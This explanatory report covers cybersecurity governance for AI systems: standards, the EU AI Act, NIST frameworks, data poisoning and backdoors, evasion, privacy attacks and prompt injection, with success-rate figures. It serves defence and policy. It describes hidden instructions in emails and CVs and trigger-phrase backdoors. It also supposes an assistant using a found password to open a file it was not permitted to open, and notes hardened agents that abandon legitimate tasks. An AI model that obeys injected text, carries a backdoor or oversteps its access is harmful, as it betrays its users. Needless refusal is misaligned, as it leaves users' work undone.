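# Cybersecurity governance for AI systems: future standards, oversight roles and responsibility

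## What AI security covers and who takes part in it

AI security means protecting AI systems, and anything they can access, from theft, tampering, disruption and hostile manipulation. An AI system here is a product or service built around one or more AI models, together with its data, software, tools and interfaces. Examples include a search engine that writes summaries and a program that drafts a company's email.

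ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. That seems right, since AI is software and needs passwords, patches and backups like any other software. AI also brings a new risk, because models learn their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by programmers. An attacker who can influence that data, or the text the model reads later, may be able to change what the system does without altering any code. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of such attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that the attacks have been demonstrated under real-world conditions and are steadily becoming more sophisticated.

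Governance means deciding what protection to require, who must provide it and who checks that they do. In late 2026, the answers came from a mix of binding law, published standards, drafts and promises, which are easy to confuse.

### The parts of an AI system

Suppose an online furniture retailer gives its customer service staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, looks up customer records, drafts replies and can send them.

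The assistant runs on a language model. The model's developer gathered a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, to use as training data. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts that text well. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A second, smaller round of training on chosen examples, called fine-tuning, shapes the model's manner and teaches it to refuse certain requests. The retailer might add its own round, using old letters to customers.

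When an employee types "answer the customer who wants a refund for the broken table", the model receives much more than that sentence. The whole input is called the prompt. It begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the assistant, followed by the employee's request. Ordinary software then adds retrieved documents, in this case the customer's email and order history. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions, so it can follow instructions hidden in the material it reads, against its user's wishes. This is called prompt injection.

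The model itself only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions in other software that its output can trigger, such as a database search or a "send" command. The tools run under accounts whose passwords or digital keys determine what they are allowed to access. The result of each action goes back into the prompt, the model produces its next output, and this repeats until the task is finished. A system that acts in this way is an AI agent. All of this runs on cloud hardware, the chips and storage usually housed in another organisation's data centre.

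Vassilev and colleagues count the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying it, and the surrounding software as components of an AI system. They describe the underlying platform separately, as something on which the system is deployed. Their catalogue covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves data-centre break-ins to older cybersecurity catalogues. This division makes sense for cataloguing attacks, but it is less useful to a retailer that loses the same customer records whether attackers exploit the model or break into the data centre.

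### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by which of three properties they damage.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information have access to it. An attacker might want to steal the assistant's customer records, system prompt, training data or weights. An outsider might send an email with hidden instructions that lead the assistant to reply with another customer's address. A rival of the developer might send the model thousands of questions and use the answers to work out how it was made. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers who study attacks on models tend to call all of this "privacy", even when the secret belongs to a company and doesn't concern anyone's private life.

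Integrity means that the system does what its owner intended. An attacker can damage it without editing any records. For example, a customer's email could steer the assistant into treating a rejected refund as approved, and the refund would be paid even though every database entry may be correct. An attacker can also interfere much earlier through data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

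Availability means that people who need the system can use it promptly. An attacker can flood the assistant with messages, as with any online service. With an AI model, an attacker can also disrupt service with less effort by sending inputs that make each answer take as much computation as possible.

The three properties describe the damage an attack does more than the method it uses. Vassilev and colleagues list hidden instructions in retrieved material under all three, since the same technique can leak a record, approve a refund or disrupt the service. They also found that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, needed a fourth heading, "misuse enablement", for attacks that get round the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's output. Suppose an employee gets the assistant to write a fraudulent letter to a bank. No secret has leaked and the service is still running.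 One could call it a failure of integrity, but the victim has no connection to the system, and the traditional scheme is mostly meant to protect the owner's assets.

### Security, safety and attacks made with AI

AI safety here means preventing harm that can happen without an attacker, although many people who work on AI safety also include deliberate misuse. If the assistant misreads a table and promises a refund of twice the sofa's price, that is a safety failure, or just a bug. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their catalogue.

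EU law draws a similar line. Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets a rule for high-risk systems, a legal class that includes many systems used in hiring. It treats robustness, which a provider may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans, separately from resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a weakness to alter how the system behaves. But the two duties overlap. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, show that both require resilience against disruptions of performance, though the causes of the disruption differ.

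Accidental faults in AI systems can be hard to tell apart from attacks. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) give the example of a training picture of a dog labelled "wolf". Somebody may have mislabelled it by mistake or planted it deliberately, but the model learns the same thing either way, and the same quality check would catch it. They therefore describe a narrow scope for AI security (protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against attack) and a broad one that adds data quality, human oversight, accuracy and similar features. They adopt the narrow scope but repeatedly bring in the broad one because the two overlap so much.

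Suppose the retailer's log shows that the assistant sent a spreadsheet of customer addresses to an outside mailbox. The assistant may have mistaken the mailbox for the delivery firm's, which would make this a safety failure. Or an email may have contained hidden instructions, which would make it an attack. A stranger possibility is that nobody misled the assistant. Told to clear a backlog, it could have found a colleague's password in an old thread and used it to open a file it was not authorized to open. That last case involves no attacker, but the assistant has still broken an access rule, and the remedies (narrower permissions, a new password, better logs) all come from the security department. A log of actions alone would not show which explanation is true, so the retailer would also need a record of what the assistant had read.

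Distinguishing failures by cause helps in deciding who is responsible for them, but is much less useful for choosing safeguards. One provision of ETSI's standard treats the causes together, requiring developers and operators to design systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure.

Attacks that use AI are different from attacks on AI systems. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a convincing fake invoice and sends it to the retailer's bookkeeper is using AI, but isn't attacking the retailer's AI assistant. If the invoice also contains hidden instructions for the assistant, the criminal is doing both. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a project to adapt the agency's general cybersecurity framework, covers the security of AI systems, AI-enabled attacks and AI-enabled defence. Bezombes and colleagues make the same division. This report is about the security of AI systems, and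 discusses AI-enabled attacks and defence where they change what that security requires.

The "SI" in the project's name stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI and leaves older documents unchanged. It also asks officials to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days, but the old one applies until Congress or a later presidential action replaces it. NIST announced that it was updating its wording, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. Its project page now uses the new term, but the draft it links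 to still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that other agencies were mixing the two terms in early December. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, so the new usage is easy to misunderstand. This report uses "AI" from here on, including when it discusses the American document.

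### The chain of actors

Most of the retailer's assistant comes from other companies. One trained the model, another built the mail product around it, and a third rents out the machines. Vassilev and colleagues observe that generative AI splits the work among organisations more than older kinds of AI did, and that a weakness in one widely used model can reach every product built on it. Each product also adds its own risks, such as access to a particular firm's records.

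The names for these parties vary. The table lists the usual names beside the terms used by ETSI and the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions as they stood in May 2026.

| Role | In the example | ETSI's term | EU AI Act's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and sells access to it | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
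| Provider | Builds the mail assistant and sells it under its own name | Developer, and often system operator | Provider; also "downstream provider", because it builds on a model |
| Deployer | The retailer | System operator; data custodian for its customer records | Deployer |
| Cloud host | Rents out chips and storage | No role of its own | No role of its own |
| User | The retailer's staff | End-user | No role of its own |
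| Person affected | The retailer's customers | Affected entity | No role of its own |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the retailer drops the mail product, buys access to a model and has its own engineers build the assistant, it becomes a developer as well as a system operator in ETSI's scheme. Under the Act it very likely becomes a provider as well as a deployer, because the definition of a provider covers anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. A business could therefore take on a provider's duties without ever selling software. A private person who uses an assistant to sort family email is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

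The cloud host physically holds the weights and the customer records, but neither list gives it a role for that. ETSI addresses it only by recommending that developers and system operators who rely on a cloud service make sure their contracts with it support the standard's requirements. Ordinary cybersecurity law may well bind the host, but its duties within these two AI documents depend largely on what its customers can negotiate, and a furniture retailer has little leverage over a cloud company.

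### Laws, standards, controls, pledges and audits

One kind of rule is a control, a specific technical or organisational safeguard. For example, a control might limit the assistant to the record of the customer whose email it is answering. The retailer can choose whether to adopt this control, unless another document or a contract requires it.

A standard is a published set of requirements that an organisation can choose to follow. Under ETSI's standard, developers and system operators "shall" give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, which would cover this control. "Shall" marks what an organisation has to do to claim that it meets the standard, while "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. That makes it a national standard in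 those countries but not a law, so the retailer has to comply only if a contract or a law refers to it.

EU law gives special status to harmonised standards, which a European body writes at the Commission's request and the EU then cites in its Official Journal. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Not every European standard has this status.

NIST's publications are voluntary too. Vassilev and colleagues state that theirs lacks "the force or effect of law". The agency's framework profile for AI has even less standing because it is still a draft. The comment period has closed, and NIST is reviewing the comments.

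A law binds whoever it names, whether they agree or not, and a public authority can enforce it. Laws tend to be less specific than standards. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to resist interference but leaves providers to choose most of the controls. The Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions apply to high-risk systems and, as Nolte and colleagues note, to general-purpose AI models under Article 55, so they could cover the model inside a retailer's mail assistant but not the assistant itself. A law can also be in force for years before a particular duty in it begins to apply. An executive order is narrower than a law; Order 14434 instructs federal agencies and does not require companies to change their vocabulary.

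A voluntary pledge is a public promise. One example is the accord that technology companies signed on the day of that order, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. A company that breaks a pledge risks embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it misled its customers, but no regulator can fine it simply for breaking the pledge.

In an audit, someone competent to judge checks whether an organisation meets a duty that comes from elsewhere. A law or a customer's contract can require an audit. Under the AI Act, the equivalent is a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. An outside body that carries out this assessment is called a conformity assessment body. To test the retailer's control, an auditor might log in as the assistant and try to open a stranger's record. If the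 attempt fails, the control worked on that day for that account. Whether it was the right control to require depends on the standard or law behind the audit, and a badly protected system can pass if that standard or law is weak.

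## Weaknesses that ordinary security controls do not remove

Even if the retailer's assistant passes that audit, the mail software has no known bugs and nobody has stolen a password, a customer's email could still steer the assistant into paying a rejected refund. This attack does not require any of the ordinary software to malfunction.

An AI-specific weakness comes from how a model learns or interprets its input, and remains even when all the surrounding software is correct. NIST's catalogue of attacks, AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al.), has nearly the same scope. It also explains why these weaknesses are hard to remove. Modern cryptography often relies on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. Nobody has such proofs for the machine learning methods in common use, so researchers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may break them.

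The catalogue separates predictive AI, which sorts or scores things (a spam filter, a face recognition system), from generative AI. Within each, it classifies attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants and controls, and how much the attacker knows. Classifying attacks by what the attacker controls is the most useful for choosing defences.

### Tampering with what the model learns

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with only some of the training examples, and the training software runs as designed. Crude poisoning makes a model worse overall, which its owner will probably notice. Poisoning that plants a backdoor is harder to spot, because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase or a small patch in the corner of an image. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor passes them.

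Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training data, say 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

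One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. So a bigger dataset doesn't weaken the attack, and it gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more serious backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

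Gibberish output is more a nuisance than a theft, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the later rounds that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. They also don't know whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. Still, their experiment shows that developers can't assume a large model is safe simply because it is large.

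The obvious defence is to screen the data. Vassilev and colleagues report that screening works better when the attacker has planted a lot of poison, so a few hundred documents among billions is close to the worst case. Other methods are meant to recover the trigger from the finished model, but they mostly assume a fixed trigger and an image classifier. The catalogue also reports that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. Further training on clean data weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but slowly.

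Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, in systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

Model poisoning changes a model directly rather than through its training data. It is a particular problem in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send their updates to a central server, which combines them. One dishonest participant can send an update that contains a backdoor. The server can reject updates that look unusual, but a careful attacker can make a harmful update look ordinary.

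A company that downloads a ready-made model runs a similar risk. A malware scanner may find a malicious program hidden in the file, but if someone has only changed the weights, there is no malicious code to detect. A digital signature proves that the file came from the supplier, but it doesn't help if the supplier's copy was already poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues call this a critical open problem.

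### Fooling a finished model

An evasion attack changes a model's input without altering its training. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a vision system misread them, and printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. People looking at the same sign or face would not be fooled. The failure is in the boundary the model has learned between categories, which can lie surprisingly close to ordinary examples.

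An attacker who has the model can calculate which small change will make it misclassify an input. An attacker who can only query the model can search for such a change, often with fewer than 1,000 queries, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Real attackers may use simpler methods. In a study described by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evasion attempts, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images.

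The best-tested defence is adversarial training, which adds attack examples with their correct labels to the training data. Another, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for some inputs and only against changes below a certain size. Both defences tend to make the model less accurate on ordinary input. Many other defences have failed. One research team got past 10 methods for detecting such attacks. Another defeated 13 published defences by designing a new attack for each.

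### Getting secrets out by asking questions

Models partly memorise their training data, and an attacker can exploit this just by using the model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a certain record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model does better on it than it would on new data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, this is enough to reveal a diagnosis. Other attacks reconstruct parts of the records themselves. Access controls don't help much, because the attacker may be a customer who is entitled to query the model.

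Here there is a defence with a proof behind it. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. In its original form it guarantees, for every possible result, that

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same with the two sides swapped. When ε is 0.1, including your record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. But more noise means a less accurate model, so organisations often choose a large ε. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used 19.61. Taken at face value, that allows a factor of more than 300 million. The real leakage is probably far smaller, since the formula describes the worst case, but then the protection rests on measurement and no longer on the proof.

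Differential privacy protects the data and does nothing against model extraction, in which a rival uses the model's answers to build one that performs similarly. Providers can limit the number of questions and look for suspicious patterns, which slows down a well-funded attacker without stopping one. (Copying the file of weights is a different matter, closer to ordinary theft.)

### Why a language model can't separate instructions from data

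Many security professionals at first thought prompt injection was a new version of an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is the language websites use to send commands to databases. On a badly written website, a visitor can type an SQL command into the surname box, and the database will carry it out.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. SQL injection can be properly fixed with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. Because the database handles commands and values differently, it treats whatever the visitor types as a value, such as a surname, rather than as a command.

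A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the whole prompt as one series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs the same calculation on all of them to predict the next. A developer can put a label around a customer's email that marks it as data, but the label is just more tokens. Training can make the model more likely to treat the email as data, but cannot guarantee it. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where an applicant includes hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview.

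David C concludes that there may never be a complete cure for prompt injection. Marking the data, training the model to put its real instructions first and scanning for attacks all reduce the risk. Blocking known phrases achieves little because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair such a program. For a language model, David C recommends assuming that the trick will sometimes work, using ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

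Attackers have begun to exploit these weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study in which the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open source software components between July and October 2026. Some were "skills", packages that teach an agent a new task. Among the skills the company flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or a related trick, and none ran malicious code on installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would have missed those attacks.

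### How often prompt injection works

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early test, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies, where it encountered hostile instructions while doing an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop them. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

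That model is long obsolete, but the two lessons about testing still apply. Testers can infer little about new attacks from a low score against old ones, or about an attacker who can try all day from a score for one attempt.

Public competitions deal with the first problem by paying people to invent attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. To succeed, a participant had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants hijacked every model at least once, and more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often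 worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

Attack success rates fell sharply during 2026, at least for some models. The table combines figures from Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6, as cited by VentureBeat, with results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, as cited in The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The Gray Swan test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

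| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no extra safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | – | 20.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | – | 5.5% after 15 |
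| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The first two rows describe the same model, so a single "injection rate" for a model means very little. OpenAI's figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, also vary with the route of attack. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of those hidden in outside material, the kind the retailer has to worry about.

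Opus 5 resisted attacks best when Anthropic added safeguards around it. One safeguard scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In browser tests, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them.

That is impressive, but it does not justify calling the problem solved. If the true attack success rate were 2%, a clean run of 129 would still happen about one time in fourteen. Even at 0.2%, about two of every 1,000 hostile messages as good as Gray Swan's would work, which matters to a company that handles a lot of email. New attacks also keep appearing. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test by a company with an interest in AI security risks, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including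 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies actually deploy them.

David C's argument has held up so far, though the remaining risk for the best-protected systems is much smaller than it was in early 2025.

### Why retraining is not a patch

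Programmers patch ordinary software by finding the faulty lines and changing them. They can then check that the old attack fails, and usually explain why it must fail. A model has no faulty line to change, so retraining shifts a huge number of weights to make bad responses less likely on examples like those in the new training data. The developer has to test whether retraining also helps against a different attack.

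Retraining a model on more known attacks does not necessarily protect it better against new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection obeyed an attack 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

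The test covered only 40 tasks, chosen because they were easy to attack, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried. The researchers think that a tool which finds a successful trick keeps rewording it, so thousands of attacks may be variations on a handful of ideas. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim to have trained against thousands of attacks.

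The team got better results by rewarding the attack tool for finding new techniques and training the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Retraining an agent to resist attacks can also make it less useful. Some hardened agents learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished. The retailer would soon remove a security patch that made its mail program refuse half its messages.

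### Three cases

A stolen password to a model server is not an AI-specific weakness, even if the thief uses it to steal the model's weights. The theft does not depend on how the model learns or reads its input, and a second login factor or changing the password promptly could have stopped it.

A poisoned public dataset is an AI-specific weakness if the poison was there when the developer collected the data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one commonly used training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest models. The attacker needs no password because anyone can edit Wikipedia. If someone instead breaks into the developer's storage and alters a clean dataset, the break-in is an ordinary security failure that ordinary controls can prevent.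 The model's susceptibility to the altered data is still AI-specific. One incident can involve both kinds of weakness, and the developer then has to fix both.

Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that Meta admitted in June 2026 that attackers had tricked its AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. They did this through conversation, without malicious code. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL have tested an automated version of this approach, which splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Across 176 scenarios, it was up to about twice as effective against some models as making the harmful request directly.

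This weakness counts as AI-specific under the definition because it lies in how the model interprets a conversation, even though human clerks can be talked out of rules too. Its effects can also reach further than one clerk's mistake, because a story that works on a chatbot can work on every copy of it the same night. The Instagram case shows that an AI-specific weakness may still need an ordinary remedy. If separate software had required proof of identity before any account changed hands, the attackers could not have got in, whatever they persuaded the chatbot to do.

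## Extending existing security frameworks to AI

Security rules sometimes fail only because nobody followed them, so it helps to know what is wrong with the existing rules before writing new ones for AI. An old rule about proving identity, for example, would have stopped the Instagram attackers if it had been followed.

A security framework is an organised set of security goals, procedures or controls. A framework gap is the difference between the protection an AI system needs against a particular attack and the protection an organisation's adopted framework provides. Such a gap can have three causes.

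An existing security framework may have no control for an attack on an AI system. For example, a company that follows a general framework will scan a downloaded model for malware, but may find no guidance in the framework on testing the model for a backdoor. Someone has to write that control, but there may be no known testing method that works.

An existing control may rest on an assumption that fails for AI. For example, rules for fixing vulnerabilities generally assume that a flaw is in the code and that a patch removes it, but a model has no faulty line to patch. This is probably the most dangerous cause of a gap, because an organisation can carry out the control faithfully, record that it did so and still be exposed.

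In other cases, a good control exists but nobody applies it. Suppose the furniture retailer's assistant runs under an administrator's account because that was quicker to set up. The retailer's framework almost certainly already requires that accounts have only the access they need, so a new standard would not help.

An organisation can find the cause of a successful attack by asking whether the attack would have failed had it followed its framework fully. If so, the organisation didn't use a control that the framework required. If the attack would have succeeded despite a control meant to stop it, an assumption behind that control was wrong.

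A security framework can apply to AI systems without mentioning them. A rule about protecting passwords, for example, works just as well for a server that runs a model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the main security frameworks weren't written with AI systems in mind, and that the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework never mention models or agents, but this doesn't prove that the frameworks have a gap.

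### How the three main frameworks work

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 is a voluntary framework that sets out security outcomes without prescribing how to achieve them. It has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function contains categories, which are divided into subcategories that each describe one outcome. For example, PR.AA-01, under "protect", is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. An organisation records which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. It can also start from a community profile, which applies the CSF to one sector or technology.

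NIST's Special Publication 800-53 supplies the methods. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), it catalogues about 1,000 controls in 20 families. Each control consists of a requirement and a discussion that explains it. The requirement often has blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities, and many controls have optional enhancements. An organisation rates the harm that a breach of its system would cause as low, moderate or high, then takes the matching baseline of controls and adjusts it. US federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, while other organisations adopt it by choice or because a contract requires it.

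ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard last revised in 2022, covers how a company manages security. The company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks there, chooses controls and checks regularly whether they work. An annex lists controls under four themes (organisational, people, physical and technological), and the company must justify leaving any of them out. An outside body can then certify the management system. A certificate shows that the company has a process for managing security, not that it is secure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company that held an ISO 27001 certificate the whole time attackers were inside the system it used to build its products.

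### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST is adapting its framework and its catalogue separately. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), is a community profile of the CSF, published as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It comments on each CSF outcome under three focus areas: "Secure" (protecting AI systems), "Defend" (defending with AI) and "Thwart" (resisting attacks made with AI).

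One example is the entry for PR.AA-01, which NIST's slide set *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) reproduces with some proposed additions. Under Secure, AI systems may need their own credentials so that the organisation can trace what they do. Under Defend, AI may detect misuse of a password that older rules would miss. Under Thwart, the draft notes that AI will make it easier for attackers to get credentials, but its only advice is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply".

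Rasmussen, a security professional who commented on the draft, counted that last phrase 151 times in 428 entries, or about 35%. This roughly indicates how much of the job NIST's team thought ordinary security already covers. It doesn't measure how much of the risk is covered, since an attacker needs a weakness in only one of the other entries.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments, some of which conflict. According to NIST, participants at the January 2026 workshop asked for examples and help with implementation, especially for small or overstretched organisations. They also asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed advice would soon be out of date. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, August 2026) likewise lists both the stability of the Profile and more specific guidance among the main themes.

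The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* summarises comments from two industry groups. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted NIST to explain how its frameworks fit together and to deal properly with AI agents. The Hacking Policy Council wanted NIST to distinguish more clearly between security risks and problems such as bias or hallucination, which organisations find and fix differently.

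In the spring, NIST set out its likely changes in papers for three working sessions. Many commenters had found the draft's priority ratings confusing because the lowest rating, "foundational", did not mean low priority, and the same outcome could have different ratings under different focus areas. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April session, NIST preferred to drop the ratings, since a hospital and a shop have different priorities and today's urgent task may soon be routine. These reasons are fair, but a small firm would lose the only part of the document it could use to decide where to start.

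Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Some thought it vague, and others thought it hid risks specific to language models, such as prompt attacks and theft of weights. NIST prefers to replace it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". The new phrase appears to claim less, because it reports only what the team found. But NIST's preferred definition of it still describes an organisation's existing security activities as sufficient for AI systems, so the disputed claim would remain in the definition.

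Some commenters wanted a separate section on agents, and others wanted additions throughout. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first May session favours additions only where agents change the risk most. It takes much the same approach to "zero trust", the practice of trusting no user, device or program by default. Another NIST *Discussion Essay* (2026), on usability, proposes a section on the AI supply chain, named roles such as developer and deployer, and a spreadsheet version. Some commenters considered an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and other components in a product, necessary for audits, while others thought the standards and tools too immature to include one. NIST leans towards including a minimum list.

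All of these are proposals. In late 2026 NIST had yet to publish the next version, the initial public draft.

### The control overlays

The second project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), adapts the controls in SP 800-53. An overlay tailors these controls to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, fill in their blanks and add guidance. The project has five use cases: generative AI such as a chat assistant, predictive AI, a single agent, several agents working together, and the work of AI developers.

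The only overlay text so far is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) issued for the January workshop. The team starts with an attack from NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, finds SP 800-53 controls that would reduce the risk, checks which of them an organisation should already have, and adapts the rest of the text to AI. For example, where the vulnerability scanning control leaves the frequency blank, the outline calls for scans when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

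According to a summary table in the outline, the overlay would expand the discussion in all 11 sample controls and fill in a blank in one, but would not change the wording of any requirement. These are only samples, and NIST has invited proposals for controls that the catalogue lacks. Still, they fit the premise in NIST's May slides that controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software".

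The outline also assumes that the organisation already applies SP 800-53's moderate baseline, a long list of controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm. A federal agency may well do so, but a furniture retailer almost certainly doesn't and would have to implement those controls before the overlay was useful. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption.

NIST planned to publish the first two volumes for comment by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. It updated the project page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, but the page still offered only the January outline. Organisations therefore have no official overlay to apply to a language model or an agent yet.

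### One control, applied to a web form and an assistant

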